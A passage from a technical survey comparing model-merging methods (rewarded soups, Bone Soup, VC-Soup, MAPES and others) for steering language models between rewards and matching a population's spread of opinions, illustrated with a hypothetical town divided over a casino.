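| Averaged logits | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Merged weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Helpfulness ingredient | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness ingredient | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour ingredient | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

The humour ingredient alone scored much higher than both methods on the average they were trying to raise, and the harmlessness ingredient scored slightly higher. The theory allows for this, because the optimum balances reward against distance from the parent, and a single ingredient may have moved further away. Shi and colleagues also caution that higher rewards do not fully justify a method. Still, the 12.8 per cent gap is between two combinations that both scored below the humour ingredient alone.

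Which method does better also depends on the weighting. Of the ten mixtures of all three objectives that Shi and colleagues tried, averaged logits did better in seven and merged weights in three, all with a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. In all ten, the merged model was more helpful, less harmless and less funny than the averaged logits with the same weights, which is direct evidence that the two methods were not interchangeable for these models. On other tasks, including summarising and safety, averaged logits generally did better than merging.

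All these results measure reward. Multi-objective decoding always picks the highest-scoring word, so it always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and the experiments produce no spread of answers to compare with a population's. With equal weights, it would answer "allow with limits" to the casino question every time, which is a total variation distance of 0.81 from the town's answers.

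## Experiments that steer a merge between rewards

Average reward is a poor measure of the spread of a model's answers, but it can test steering. If a user wants a certain trade-off between two rewards, the merge family should contain a model that scores well on it, and the user should be able to find that model. Experiments support the first condition well and the second less well. Few test whether a steered model would faithfully represent a group of people.

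### Rewarded soups

The procedure of Rame and colleagues, which trains one ingredient per reward and then searches the merge family for each user's best model, rests on two working hypotheses. The first extends linear mode connectivity to rewards. For every reward R_k and every choice of coefficients,

R_k(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢ R_k(θᵢ)

Under the first hypothesis, if two ingredients score 0.8 and 0.4 on a reward, their even merge must score at least 0.6. On a chart with one reward on each axis, the merges lie on or above the straight line between the ingredients. The second hypothesis is that the merges cover the whole Pareto front, so that for every optimal trade-off, some merge achieves it. "Optimal" here means the best the same training procedure can reach, since better data or a better algorithm could move the front.

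Rame and colleagues tested both hypotheses on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using their two rewards, one for complete summaries and one for accurate summaries. The merges lay above the straight line. To compare whole fronts, they measured hypervolume, which in their paper is the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and the older method of retraining on each mixture of the rewards scored 0.340, so merging was about 8 per cent worse. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and retraining scored 1.186, so merging was about 1 per cent better. Merging needed only two training runs. On their other text tasks, they compared the merges with at most one retrained model, trained on the plain average of the rewards, so those results are weaker evidence for the second hypothesis.

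A front above the straight line is good for steering, but it also means that the merge is not a linear pool of its ingredients' responses. A linear pool, which picks an ingredient at random for each request with probabilities λᵢ, would get an average reward exactly equal to the right-hand side of the inequality. In the casino town, suppose each group gives its favourite answer a reward of 1, the compromise 0.7 and the other group's favourite 0. The linear pool's average reward from each group is then 0.538, and the logarithmic pool's is 0.603 because it gives the compromise more often. Shifting towards the compromise can therefore improve the front even though it makes the responses match the population less well. A merged model could also beat the line by writing better, without changing how often it takes each position.

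Lemma 1 of the paper shows what the second hypothesis implies for users. Suppose a user's reward is a weighted sum of the trained rewards, R̂ = Σ μᵢRᵢ, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. If the merge family covers the Pareto front, then some merge is the best available model for that user. Replacing a model with one that does at least as well on every reward cannot lower R̂, so some model that maximizes R̂ is on the front. The merge family contains a model with the same rewards and therefore the same R̂.

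The condition on R̂ excludes several kinds of user. One is a user who wants less of a quality that the developers rewarded, which would need a negative weight. Another is a resident whose main concern about the casino is traffic, if no ingredient learned anything about traffic. A third is a reader who wants every summary to be both complete and accurate. If two models have the same average completeness and accuracy, a weighted sum gives them the same average score, even if one combines both qualities in each summary and the other alternates between them. Rame and colleagues accept that weighted sums leave out some human preferences, but in image captioning they found that merging also helped on measures that were not weighted sums of the trained ones.

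### One front, many models

Each point on a chart of a Pareto front is a different model. To chart the front for two rewards, *MapReduce LoRA* (2025), which merges image generators, built merges at eleven coefficient settings, from all of one ingredient to all of the other, and scored each merge separately. For three rewards, it used thirteen settings.

The front therefore comes from the whole family of merges, and a fixed merge is one point on it. Suppose two ingredient models score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two rewards, and their even merge scores (0.7, 0.7). A user who weights the rewards 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.9 from the first ingredient and 0.7 from the even merge. A user who weights them equally gets 0.5 from either ingredient and 0.7 from the merge. If the whole family is available, each user can have the model that is better for them. If a developer releases only the even merge, both users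 get 0.7.

A single model can still produce a front if it is trained to. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the user's weights on the rewards at the start of the prompt as numbers. They trained one model to respond to these numbers, with a penalty when its rewards strayed too far from the requested values. They report better control and a better front than with rewarded soups. Their model learned what the numbers in the prompt mean, but ingredients trained on one reward each had no reason to learn this, so averaging them is unlikely to produce the skill.

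### Changing the ingredients

Plain soups can miss the best trade-off even when each ingredient is perfect for its own reward. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two model weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best models for the separate rewards are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their even merge is (2, 0). For a user who weights the rewards equally, the best model is (2, −0.6). Its y is closer to −1 than to 1 because r₂ falls off faster in y than r₁ does. The even merge earns 0.9 less than this model.

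Part of the shortfall comes from the coefficients and part from the ingredient models. Setting the second ingredient's coefficient to 0.71 reduces the shortfall from 0.9 to 0.26, even though the user cares equally about both rewards. No coefficient removes the rest, because the best model does not lie on the line between the ingredients.

Xie and colleagues move the line by training each ingredient on a mixture of all the rewards. An ingredient's main reward gets weight β, and the other rewards split the remaining weight equally. With β = 0.6, the ingredients in the example are (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their even merge is (2, −0.58), which is less than 0.001 short of the optimum.

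The coefficients then need a conversion, since each ingredient already stands for a mixture. If the columns of a matrix B list the reward weights behind each ingredient, a user with weights μ gets the coefficients

λ = B⁻¹μ

With β at 0.6, a user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the first ingredient unchanged. A user who wants only the first reward gets coefficients of 3 and −2. Negative coefficients take the model beyond the ingredients, outside the merge family as defined so far, and can reduce the user's reward. In the example, the second user ends up at about (1, 0.06) and loses 0.87 of reward, whereas a plain soup would have given them the perfect model, (1, 1).

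Extrapolating beyond the ingredient models worked better in the experiments with language models. Xie and colleagues report that models extrapolated from ingredients trained on mixed rewards beat ingredients trained on a single reward, even on that reward. They attribute this to steadier training, because several reward models can correct one another's errors. They tested β values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in short training runs and kept the value that gave the best Pareto front.

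The table compares the two methods on six trade-offs. The first three rows use Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the others use T5-large, a smaller model. Hypervolume here is measured from a poor reference point, so higher is better. The order score is the share of pairs of user weights for which the rewards move in the right direction, meaning that the user who puts more weight on a reward gets a model that scores higher on it.

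| Trade-off | Hypervolume, rewarded soup | Hypervolume, Bone Soup | Order score, rewarded soup | Order score, Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful or harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Helpful or humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faithful or preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Factual or relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complete or relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
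| Factual or complete | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Bone Soup had the better front every time, but its order score was slightly lower on two of the trade-offs. The new ingredients may not account for all of the improvement, because Xie and colleagues also moved their merged models 10 to 50 per cent further from the starting model and found on the first trade-off that this step alone improved the front. Converting the user's weights into coefficients also mattered. When they kept the new ingredients but used the weights directly as coefficients, the result was worse than a rewarded soup on the last trade-off and only slightly better on the other two question-answering ones. All the judges were reward models or GPT-4. *Merge and Guide* later used Bone Soup as its first stage and added merged value models to guide the writing.

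### Moving several attributes at once

A user may want to set more than two qualities, and changing one should not affect the others. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) report in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* that changing one quality mostly leaves the others unchanged. An earlier version, *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

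They chose five attributes of style (simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour) and fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 for each, one for each extreme. For simplicity, one copy learned from children's stories and the other from chapters of novels. The coefficient α sets a merged model's position between the two extremes of an attribute. The coefficient λ sets that attribute's share in the average across all five, and the shares sum to one. Each merged model continued 1,000 story prompts three times, and a classifier scored the text for every attribute.

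With one attribute at a time, the score rose smoothly as α went from 0 to 1, and almost linearly for politeness, formality and simplicity. Scores for sentiment and humour levelled off near one or both ends, so the same change in α had a large effect in some parts of the range and almost none in others. The trend continued beyond the models being merged, to about α = −1 and α = 2. Outside that range, the text deteriorated and the scores became erratic.

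With all five attributes in the average, raising one attribute's α raised its score and had little effect on the other four. That score rose more when the attribute had a larger share λ. Because the shares must sum to one, a user who wants all five attributes to be strong can give each only a fifth of the average. The merged models also tended to be closer to the original Llama 2 than the models they were averaged from, which is consistent with a weaker style.

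Some attributes interfered with one another. When Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis mixed the humorous, formal and simple models, the humour and formality scores did not rise steadily as the mixture moved towards the matching model. Some of the other models also scored high on these attributes, and the most neutral text came from the mixtures in between. Formality showed a similar pattern when mixed with positive sentiment and politeness. The settings still worked as expected until a correlated attribute's share passed roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the models' weight changes were nearly at right angles to each other, which may explain why interference was rare. The humour models' changes were furthest from right angles, for instance with those of the politeness models.

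Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis suggest that some attributes may be inherently correlated, since polite text might always be more formal. The same could be true of political and moral views. If people who favour the casino also tend to favour low taxes, a model trained on their answers will probably learn both positions, and raising its coefficient will shift the merged model towards both.

### From a user's weights to the coefficients

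A good front shows that good trade-offs exist somewhere in the family. Control accuracy, which is how close the model comes to what the user asked for, has to be measured separately. Rame and colleagues mostly measured fronts, but they checked control in one captioning experiment, where using the user's weights directly as coefficients came close to the best reward in the family. Xie and colleagues measured both, but their order score doesn't measure distance, so a family in which every setting gave nearly the same model would still score a perfect 1.00 if the tiny differences had the right sign.

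Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis measured how smoothly attributes respond, not whether they reach a requested level. *Personality Vector* (2025) likewise found a correlation above 0.9 between the coefficient on a personality-trained model and its score on a standard personality questionnaire. The correlation could be that high even if the model moved only half as far as the user wanted.

Direct measurements of accuracy come from a different technique. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer a model by changing its internal activity while it runs, not its weights. They first measured how strongly a trait appeared at each setting, then used those measurements to choose the setting for a requested intensity. The average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model, but the method could reach only 14 to 22 of the 28 requested levels. Developers could calibrate a merge family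 in the same way and report both the average error and the number of requested levels it can reach.

Other experiments suggest that the user's weights are often the wrong coefficients. In *RecSoup* (2026), which merges recommendation models, the front was consistently worse with the user's weights than with learned coefficients. The per-prompt oracle in *Evolutionary Soups* gained between 1.5 and 13.1 per cent on a safety dataset and up to 24.7 per cent on summaries, depending on the user's priorities, though a single setting other than the user's weights might gain less if used for every prompt.

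*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of direct weighting. Their method shows a user pairs of outputs, estimates from the user's choices how much weight they give each reward, and uses the estimates as merge coefficients, so users don't have to choose numbers themselves. In image captioning, they had 21 ingredients and compared each resulting merge with the single ingredients, an equal merge and 20 random merges. They scored every model by the weighted reward, using the same estimated weights. In 125 of 126 comparisons, another model beat the merge, and that model was always a single ingredient.

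Yet users did not necessarily prefer a model with a higher weighted reward. Shen and colleagues had simulated users judge summaries of X-ray reports. After 100 choices per user, the merges beat an equal merge 53.5 percentage points more often than models selected for their weighted reward did. This finding and the previous one come from different tasks, so they do not prove that reward and preference conflict for the same models, but they do show that weighted reward is not a safe measure of what a user wants.

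### Reward scores and a group's views

The rewards in these experiments are mostly qualities of a text, such as completeness, humour or harmlessness. A family of merged models that is good at trading off these qualities suits the trade-off steerable benchmark of Sorensen and colleagues. Steerable pluralism requires more when the attribute to steer towards is a group of people, because the model then has to reflect what the group believes.

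Average reward cannot settle this, even when the reward model is trained on the group's own judgements, because many different distributions of answers can have the same average. With the casino rewards used above, group A's real answers (0.80, 0.19 and 0.01) get an average reward of 0.933 from group A. A model that always says "allow" gets the highest score, 1, by exaggerating the group's preference. A model that says "allow" with probability 0.933 and "refuse" with probability 0.067 gets the same score as the real group, but it never gives the compromise answer, and its total variation distance from the group is 0.19.

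Shen and colleagues came closer to testing fidelity by checking whether users prefer the model built for them. They had a language model play different readers, such as a literary reader and a librarian, from written descriptions. In all six pairs they tested, each reader preferred their own merged model to the other reader's. When they gradually changed the choices from those of a literary reader to those of a genre reader, the literary reader liked the resulting merged models less and the genre reader generally liked them more. This is good evidence that the coefficients carry information about the user. But the same language model made the choices and judged the results, and in the only human test, one of the researchers played two roles. Preferring one's own model to someone else's also shows only that it fits better than the other model does.

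Their comparisons with other methods help to show how much the merge family itself contributes. The table below gives the percentage of decided contests that the personalised merge won against each method. The first row is for an equal merge, which was the same for every user. In the second row, that merge also received a system prompt listing principles that another language model had inferred from the user's choices. The third row is for a separate model fine-tuned on each user's choices.

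| Opponent | Choices per user | X-ray summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 100 | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Equal merge with inferred principles | 100 | 74.4 | 48.2 | 44.0 |
| Separately trained model | 100 | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |
| Equal merge | 500 | 88.4 | 78.7 | 76.1 |
| Equal merge with inferred principles | 500 | 88.6 | 59.5 | 52.6 |
| Separately trained model | 500 | 57.6 | 16.0 | 49.0 |

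Choosing coefficients for each user clearly beat giving everyone the equal merge. With 100 choices, a good prompt to the fixed merge did slightly better on captions and stories than changing the coefficients. With 500 choices, changing the coefficients did better on all three tasks, but only narrowly on stories. Training a separate model was usually at least as good as either, but it requires a new training run for every user.

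## Experiments that merge models trained on conflicting preferences

The rewards in most steering experiments conflict only in part. A summary, for example, can be both complete and accurate. In the casino town, however, an answer that pleases one group usually displeases the other. Several experiments have used preferences or training goals that conflict more openly than those rewards, but none merges two models with opposite views and then measures which views remain in the merged model. Most handle the conflict another way, often before averaging any weights.

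### One preference from each opposed pair

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used six preferences in three opposed pairs. Answers could be understandable to a child in elementary school or only to a PhD student in the field, concise or full of background, and friendly or unfriendly. Each simulated user picked one preference from each pair, which makes eight possible users.

For each preference, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts and choose the one that fitted better. They trained reward models on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to tune a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Tulu model for each preference. For each user, they averaged the weights of the three copies that matched the user's preferences.

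The experiment compared this merge with five other methods on 50 prompts for each of the eight users. A judge compared two methods' answers on each of the user's three preferences, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The method with the higher total won. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others, excluding ties.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge (%) | Human judges (%) |
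|---|---|---|
| Parent model, without the user's preferences | 44.04 | 42.36 |
| Ordinary training on general preferences | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Parent model with the preferences in the prompt | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Reinforcement learning with the preferences in the prompt | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Merged weights | 55.23 | 55.29 |

Merging ranked first when GPT-4 was the judge, but human judges preferred the model trained on all eight preference combinations, with the preferences written into its prompts. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 favoured merging by 174 to 154 and people favoured the prompted model by 86 to 67, though either margin could easily be due to chance. Averages calculated from the detailed human results differ somewhat from the published ones, but merging ranks first in neither set. The calculated averages are 54.2 per cent for merging,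 57.2 for reinforcement learning with prompts and 57.5 for fine-tuning on preferred answers.

An answer can also win without satisfying all three preferences, since two wins and a loss still give a positive total. In one sample, a merged model meant to be simple, informative and sarcastic explained in two plain sentences that a banana is a fruit, with no sarcasm.

None of the eight combinations contains both preferences from a pair. Jang and colleagues later added sassy and sarcastic styles, making 16 combinations, but each user still had only one style. In that larger test, merging won 59.06 per cent of decided contests against the model trained with prompts. They report no merge of the child's version with the expert's, or of the friendly model with the unfriendly one.

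The user therefore settles each conflict by choosing a side, and merging combines only preferences that one answer can satisfy. This is useful for steerable pluralism because, with ten opposed pairs of preferences, training 20 ingredient models would be enough to cover 1,024 kinds of user. A merged model could serve a resident who opposes the casino and supports a new bus lane. But a resident who cares only about the casino would get one group's ingredient model unchanged, and the experiment gives no evidence about merging the two groups' models.

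### Training on examples where the values agree

Xu and colleagues deal with conflict before training. Their method, VC-Soup, starts with the usual preference pairs. A reward model for each value scores the chosen and the rejected response in each pair. After putting the scores on a common scale, the method calculates the gap gᵢ, which is value i's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. With n values, the consistency score of the pair is

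VC = Σ gᵢ / (√n √(Σ gᵢ²))

The score is the cosine of the angle between the list of gaps and a list of ones. It equals 1 when the chosen response is ahead by the same margin on every value, and −1 when the rejected response is. If the chosen response is ahead by 2 on helpfulness and behind by 1 on harmlessness, the score is 0.32.

The developer discards every pair whose score is below a threshold. With two values, a threshold of about 0.7 leaves almost no pairs on which the values disagree. The developer then uses direct preference optimisation to train one model per value on that value's remaining pairs, merges the models at many coefficient settings, scores the merges on a small validation set and keeps those on the Pareto front.

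Xu and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives average reward scores for the two values, with filtering at a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| Helpfulness model, all pairs | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Harmlessness model, all pairs | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Merge of models trained on all pairs | 1.624 | −0.010 |
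| Helpfulness model, filtered pairs | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Harmlessness model, filtered pairs | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| VC-Soup (filtering and merging) | 2.199 | 0.568 |

VC-Soup clearly beat the merge of models trained on all pairs, but so did the helpfulness model trained on filtered pairs, without any merging. Much of the improvement therefore came from the choice of training data. The merge of models trained on all pairs still scored higher than the parent model on both values, and far above the straight line between the scores of the two models it combined.

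Filtering made the models being merged more alike. The models trained on all pairs differ by 3.99 in helpfulness and 3.67 in harmlessness, while the filtered models differ by only 0.85 and 0.59. Xu and colleagues also found that the filtered models' weights were closer together and had changed in more similar directions, which makes averaging safer. But they report that stricter filtering shortens the Pareto front, so users have fewer trade-offs to choose from. A user who wants the most harmless model could get a score of 1.115 from a model trained on all pairs, but only 0.710 from a filtered one.

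A test with honesty as a third value gave a similar result. The average score over the three values was 0.191 for an ordinary merge and 2.387 for VC-Soup. The ordinary merge did worse than the honesty model trained on all its pairs, which scored 1.465 on its own. VC-Soup still scored only 0.106 on harmlessness, well below the unfiltered harmlessness model's 1.115.

These results are encouraging for a developer who wants one assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, because many responses are better on all three counts. They are less encouraging for pluralism, because the discarded examples are those where the values differ.

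The casino question is an extreme case. Suppose again that each group gives its favourite answer a reward of 1, the compromise 0.7 and the other group's favourite 0. Group A's judgements then contain three pairs:

| Group A's judgement | Gap for A | Gap for B | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow" over "refuse" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Allow" over "allow with limits" | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.37 |
| "Allow with limits" over "refuse" | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.37 |

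With a threshold of 0.7, no pair survives, so the models learn nothing about the casino from either group. With a threshold of 0.3, group A's model learns only that limits are better than refusal, and by symmetry group B's model learns only that limits are better than full permission. Both models would then favour the compromise, limits, even before merging.

### Keeping one side at each parameter

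A developer can also keep the conflicting models and change the merging rule. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) train specialists in four values: instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Each specialist is an adapter, a small set of trainable weights attached to a frozen parent model. They assign each preference pair to the value on which the chosen response has the largest advantage over the rejected one.

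Their rule keeps only the largest 20 per cent of each specialist's changes and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the remaining changes at each parameter. If the total is positive, it averages only the positive changes, and if negative, only the negative ones. If the changes cancel exactly, the rule takes the sign from estimates of which direction would improve each value. A specialist can count up to twice as much as another in the average if its change matches the direction that would improve its own value, but this weighting never reverses the sign.

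Suppose the four changes at one parameter are 0.04, 0.02, −0.05 and 0. Their sum is positive (0.01), so the rule drops −0.05, the largest change in magnitude, and the specialist that produced it has no effect on the parameter's final value. With equal weights, the merged change is 0.03, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.0025.

With two groups, the rule would keep the larger change in full wherever the groups changed a parameter in opposite directions. A group whose training produced smaller changes, perhaps because its members had milder preferences, could have most of its conflicting changes discarded, whereas an ordinary average would include them. The merged model might still reflect that group's view, because a model's behaviour depends on many parameters together, so one would have to test the model to find out.

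Kim and Lee did test their merges, on five benchmarks. The scores below are averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 41.18 |
| Ordinary average of the four specialists | 46.36 |
| MAPES merge before further training | 35.70 |
| MAPES merge after further preference training | 46.39 |
| Full MAPES method | 49.02 |

The selective merge did much worse than the ordinary average of the same specialists, and worse than the parent. On a test that compares open-ended answers with a reference model's, its win rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 29.8 per cent for the parent. Its predictions were also far from those of all four specialists. Further preference training brought it roughly level with the ordinary average. The full method also pulls the merged model's predictions towards an average of the specialists' logits, which is a logarithmic pool. If the specialists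 disagreed as strongly as the casino groups, this step would favour the compromise.

After the whole procedure, a smaller MAPES model nearly matched the specialists in instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness, but trailed the specialist in truthfulness. So the method didn't erase any of the four values. However, these values are far from opposed. The directions in weight space that would improve each of them had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, and all the similarities were positive, so a small step in some shared direction would improve all four. At 71 per cent of the parameters examined, the four directions did not all have the same sign, compared with the 87.5 per cent expected if the signs were random and independent.

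### Merging a dozen unrelated models

The models in these studies all come from one team's training procedure. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) instead merged other people's published models, which had overlapping or conflicting aims. They started from four parent models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and collected 12 fine-tuned versions of each. They merged 15 random sets each of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, as well as all 12 together. They tried six merging methods and scored the results on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

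The oldest method, task arithmetic, was the only one with reliable gains. It adds the ingredients' weight changes to the parent, but this study's settings divide the sum by the number of ingredients, which makes it ordinary weight averaging. The table compares it with TIES, whose trimming and sign selection MAPES builds on, and with Iso-C, which makes the merged weight change equally strong in all its main directions. Results are changes in accuracy relative to the parent, in percentage points, averaged over the four parents.

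| Models merged | Ordinary averages that beat the parent (%) | Change, ordinary average | Change, TIES | Change, Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 88 | +0.50 | +0.14 | −1.23 |
| 6 | 100 | +0.74 | +0.18 | −1.97 |
| 12 | 100 | +1.02 | +0.13 | −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their parents, and as a group they scored 1.11 points below their parents on average. Averaging them still produced a slightly better model. When all 12 were merged, the merged model also beat the best individual fine-tuned model for three of the four parents.

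The merged model succeeded because it stayed close to its parent, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve the ingredients' differences. Hitit and colleagues found that the ingredients' changes were almost at right angles to each other, so averaging them produced a much smaller change. If 12 such changes have equal length, their average is only 29 per cent as long as each one and contains each change at a twelfth of its original strength. Multiplying the averaged change by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 had little effect on accuracy.

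TIES was more fragile. Hitit and colleagues had to scale its merged weight changes down to a tenth of their size because larger changes reduced accuracy. They suggest that trimming and sign selection keep large, unrelated changes that would otherwise cancel out. This may also explain why the MAPES merge scored so badly before its extra training.

Two of the 12 versions of the smallest Llama model used for merging had conflicting values. One was trained for safety, and the other was "abliterated", or altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The cosine similarity between their weight changes was 0.000, so models can behave in opposite ways without having opposite weight changes. An average of the two would contain both changes at half strength, but its weights alone do not show whether it would refuse harmful requests, and none of the study's 16 benchmarks measures refusal.

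In a separate test, Hitit and colleagues merged models specialized in mathematics and medicine with almost no loss in either subject. They conclude that merging works better when the models have different tasks. A mathematics question rarely requires medical knowledge, but groups with opposed values give different answers to the same question.

### Ingredients that have learned both behaviours

The most promising result for a fixed merge comes from models that differ in how they answer. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set out to build one model that would either reason at length before answering or answer directly, depending on the prompt. They trained a separate model for each mode and averaged the two.

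The merged model could no longer switch properly between wordy and brief answers. Changing the coefficients made its answers longer or shorter under both prompts together. At most settings it was either wordy under both prompts or brief under both, depending on which ingredient model had the larger coefficient.

Kim and colleagues then trained each ingredient on a mixture of 70 per cent examples from its own mode and 30 per cent from the other. Over a wide range of coefficients, merges of these ingredients gave short answers when prompted for them and long answers when prompted for reasoning. Mixtures also helped with ordinary skills. When the ingredients had trained only on mathematics or only on code, raising the code model's coefficient cut accuracy on a mathematics test from about 85 per cent to below 50. Ingredients trained on mixtures of the two subjects did well on both.

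Their full method repeats this process in rounds. After each round, the merge with the best average score becomes the parent for the next, and the results at different coefficients guide the choice of new mixtures. Its average scores for mathematics, code and instruction-following were higher than those of all the other merging methods they tried.

They attribute the original failure to distance in weight space, and they found that accuracy dropped along the line between ingredients that had each trained on one objective. For the two modes, another possible explanation is that an ingredient that has seen only one mode has had no chance to learn that the prompt should change its behaviour. Training on a mixture would fix this even if it didn't bring the weights closer together.

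This suggests a way to make a fixed merge steerable between opposed groups. A developer could train each ingredient on both groups' answers, with a label in every prompt showing whose view to give. A resident could then ask the merged model for either view without changing any coefficients. But each ingredient would already have learned both views, so merging might offer little improvement over a single model trained on all the data. The groups would also have to share their data, whereas ordinary merging lets each group train its model separately.

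Without labels, mixed data would have a different effect. Suppose the developer fine-tunes group A's ingredient on casino answers of which 70 per cent come from group A and 30 per cent from group B, and reverses the shares for group B's ingredient. If the models learn these distributions exactly, the logarithmic pool of the two is very close to the town:

| | Allow | Allow with limits | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
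| Group A's ingredient | 0.563 | 0.19 | 0.247 |
| Group B's ingredient | 0.247 | 0.19 | 0.563 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.398 | 0.203 | 0.398 |
| Whole town | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |

The total variation distance between the pool and the town is 0.013, compared with 0.325 when each ingredient learns from only one group. The compromise gains little because neither ingredient gives any answer a very low probability. But group A's ingredient is now 0.237 away from group A's real answers, so the merge family can no longer represent either group faithfully.

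Modes are also an imperfect analogy for values. Reasoning at length and answering directly are usually meant to reach the same correct answer, so examples of one mode do not teach the model that the other's answers are wrong, whereas opposed groups disagree about which answer is best. The experiment's prompts always indicated the mode, but someone who asks about a casino may not say whose view they want. Kim and colleagues also trained only on example answers, while developers often teach values through comparisons between responses. Unlabelled comparisons pooled from both casino groups would act more like an averaged reward, which favours the compromise.

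## Measurements of answer distributions from a single set of weights

A fixed merge is a single set of weights, so it can match a population's answers only if one network can. Surveys allow a direct test because they record how often people chose each option. In such tests, ordinary alignment training often moves a model's answers away from the human ones. Merging the aligned model with its pre-alignment version can help a little, and training on survey answers helps much more.

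### How alignment training changes the spread of answers

Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers with international opinion surveys, before and after alignment. For Gemma-7B, the Jensen-Shannon distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart, half the aligned model's distance from the American answers. The distance also rose for every version of Llama they tested. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but they could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models they compared were the same model before and after alignment.

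The usual training goal may explain the narrowing. The model that best meets it gives each answer a probability proportional to the parent's probability times exp(R/β), so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in frequency. Suppose a parent model already matches the casino town, with 0.405 for "allow" and 0.19 and 0.405 for the other two answers, and a reward model scores "allow" 0.2 higher than the others. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "allow" by e², or about 7.4, and the shares become 0.83, 0.05 and 0.11.

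A larger and newer test gives a more mixed picture. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas, and asked 45 models to predict how a described population would respond. Their score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

where P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and U gives every option the same probability. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even guess scores 0, and anything worse than an even guess is negative. In practice they replace TV(P, U) with its average over the dataset, because it would be zero for a question on which people split evenly. In the casino town, the even guess has a total variation distance of 0.143 and the logarithmic pool one of 0.325, so by the formula above the pool would score −127.

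The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. For 13 models, Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared the base version, which had only been pretrained, with the instruction-tuned version, which had also learned to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score once normalised entropy passed about 0.8. Normalised entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people spread evenly over all the options. It is 0.49 for each casino group and 0.95 for the whole town, so tuning would probably help a model imitate either group but make it worse at imitating the town.

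They also split the effect of tuning into a loss of 1.74 points from lower entropy and a gain of 6.46 points from tuning's other effects, probably including better instruction following.

However, the two versions had to answer in different ways. For base models, Hu, Baumann and colleagues read off the probabilities of the option letters. They asked tuned models to state percentages, because this gave those models much better scores. A tuned model can therefore score well by correctly stating that 60 per cent of people would say yes, even if it says yes every time it is asked for its own answer. Distributional pluralism depends on how often the model itself gives each answer.

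On that stricter test, tuning can make a model match human answers much less closely. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to each answer letter on questions from American opinion polls. They compared these with the human answers using Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far along an ordered scale. The distance was 0.173 for the base model, 0.178 for an even guess across the options, and 0.308 for the chat version.

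### Merging a tuned model with its base

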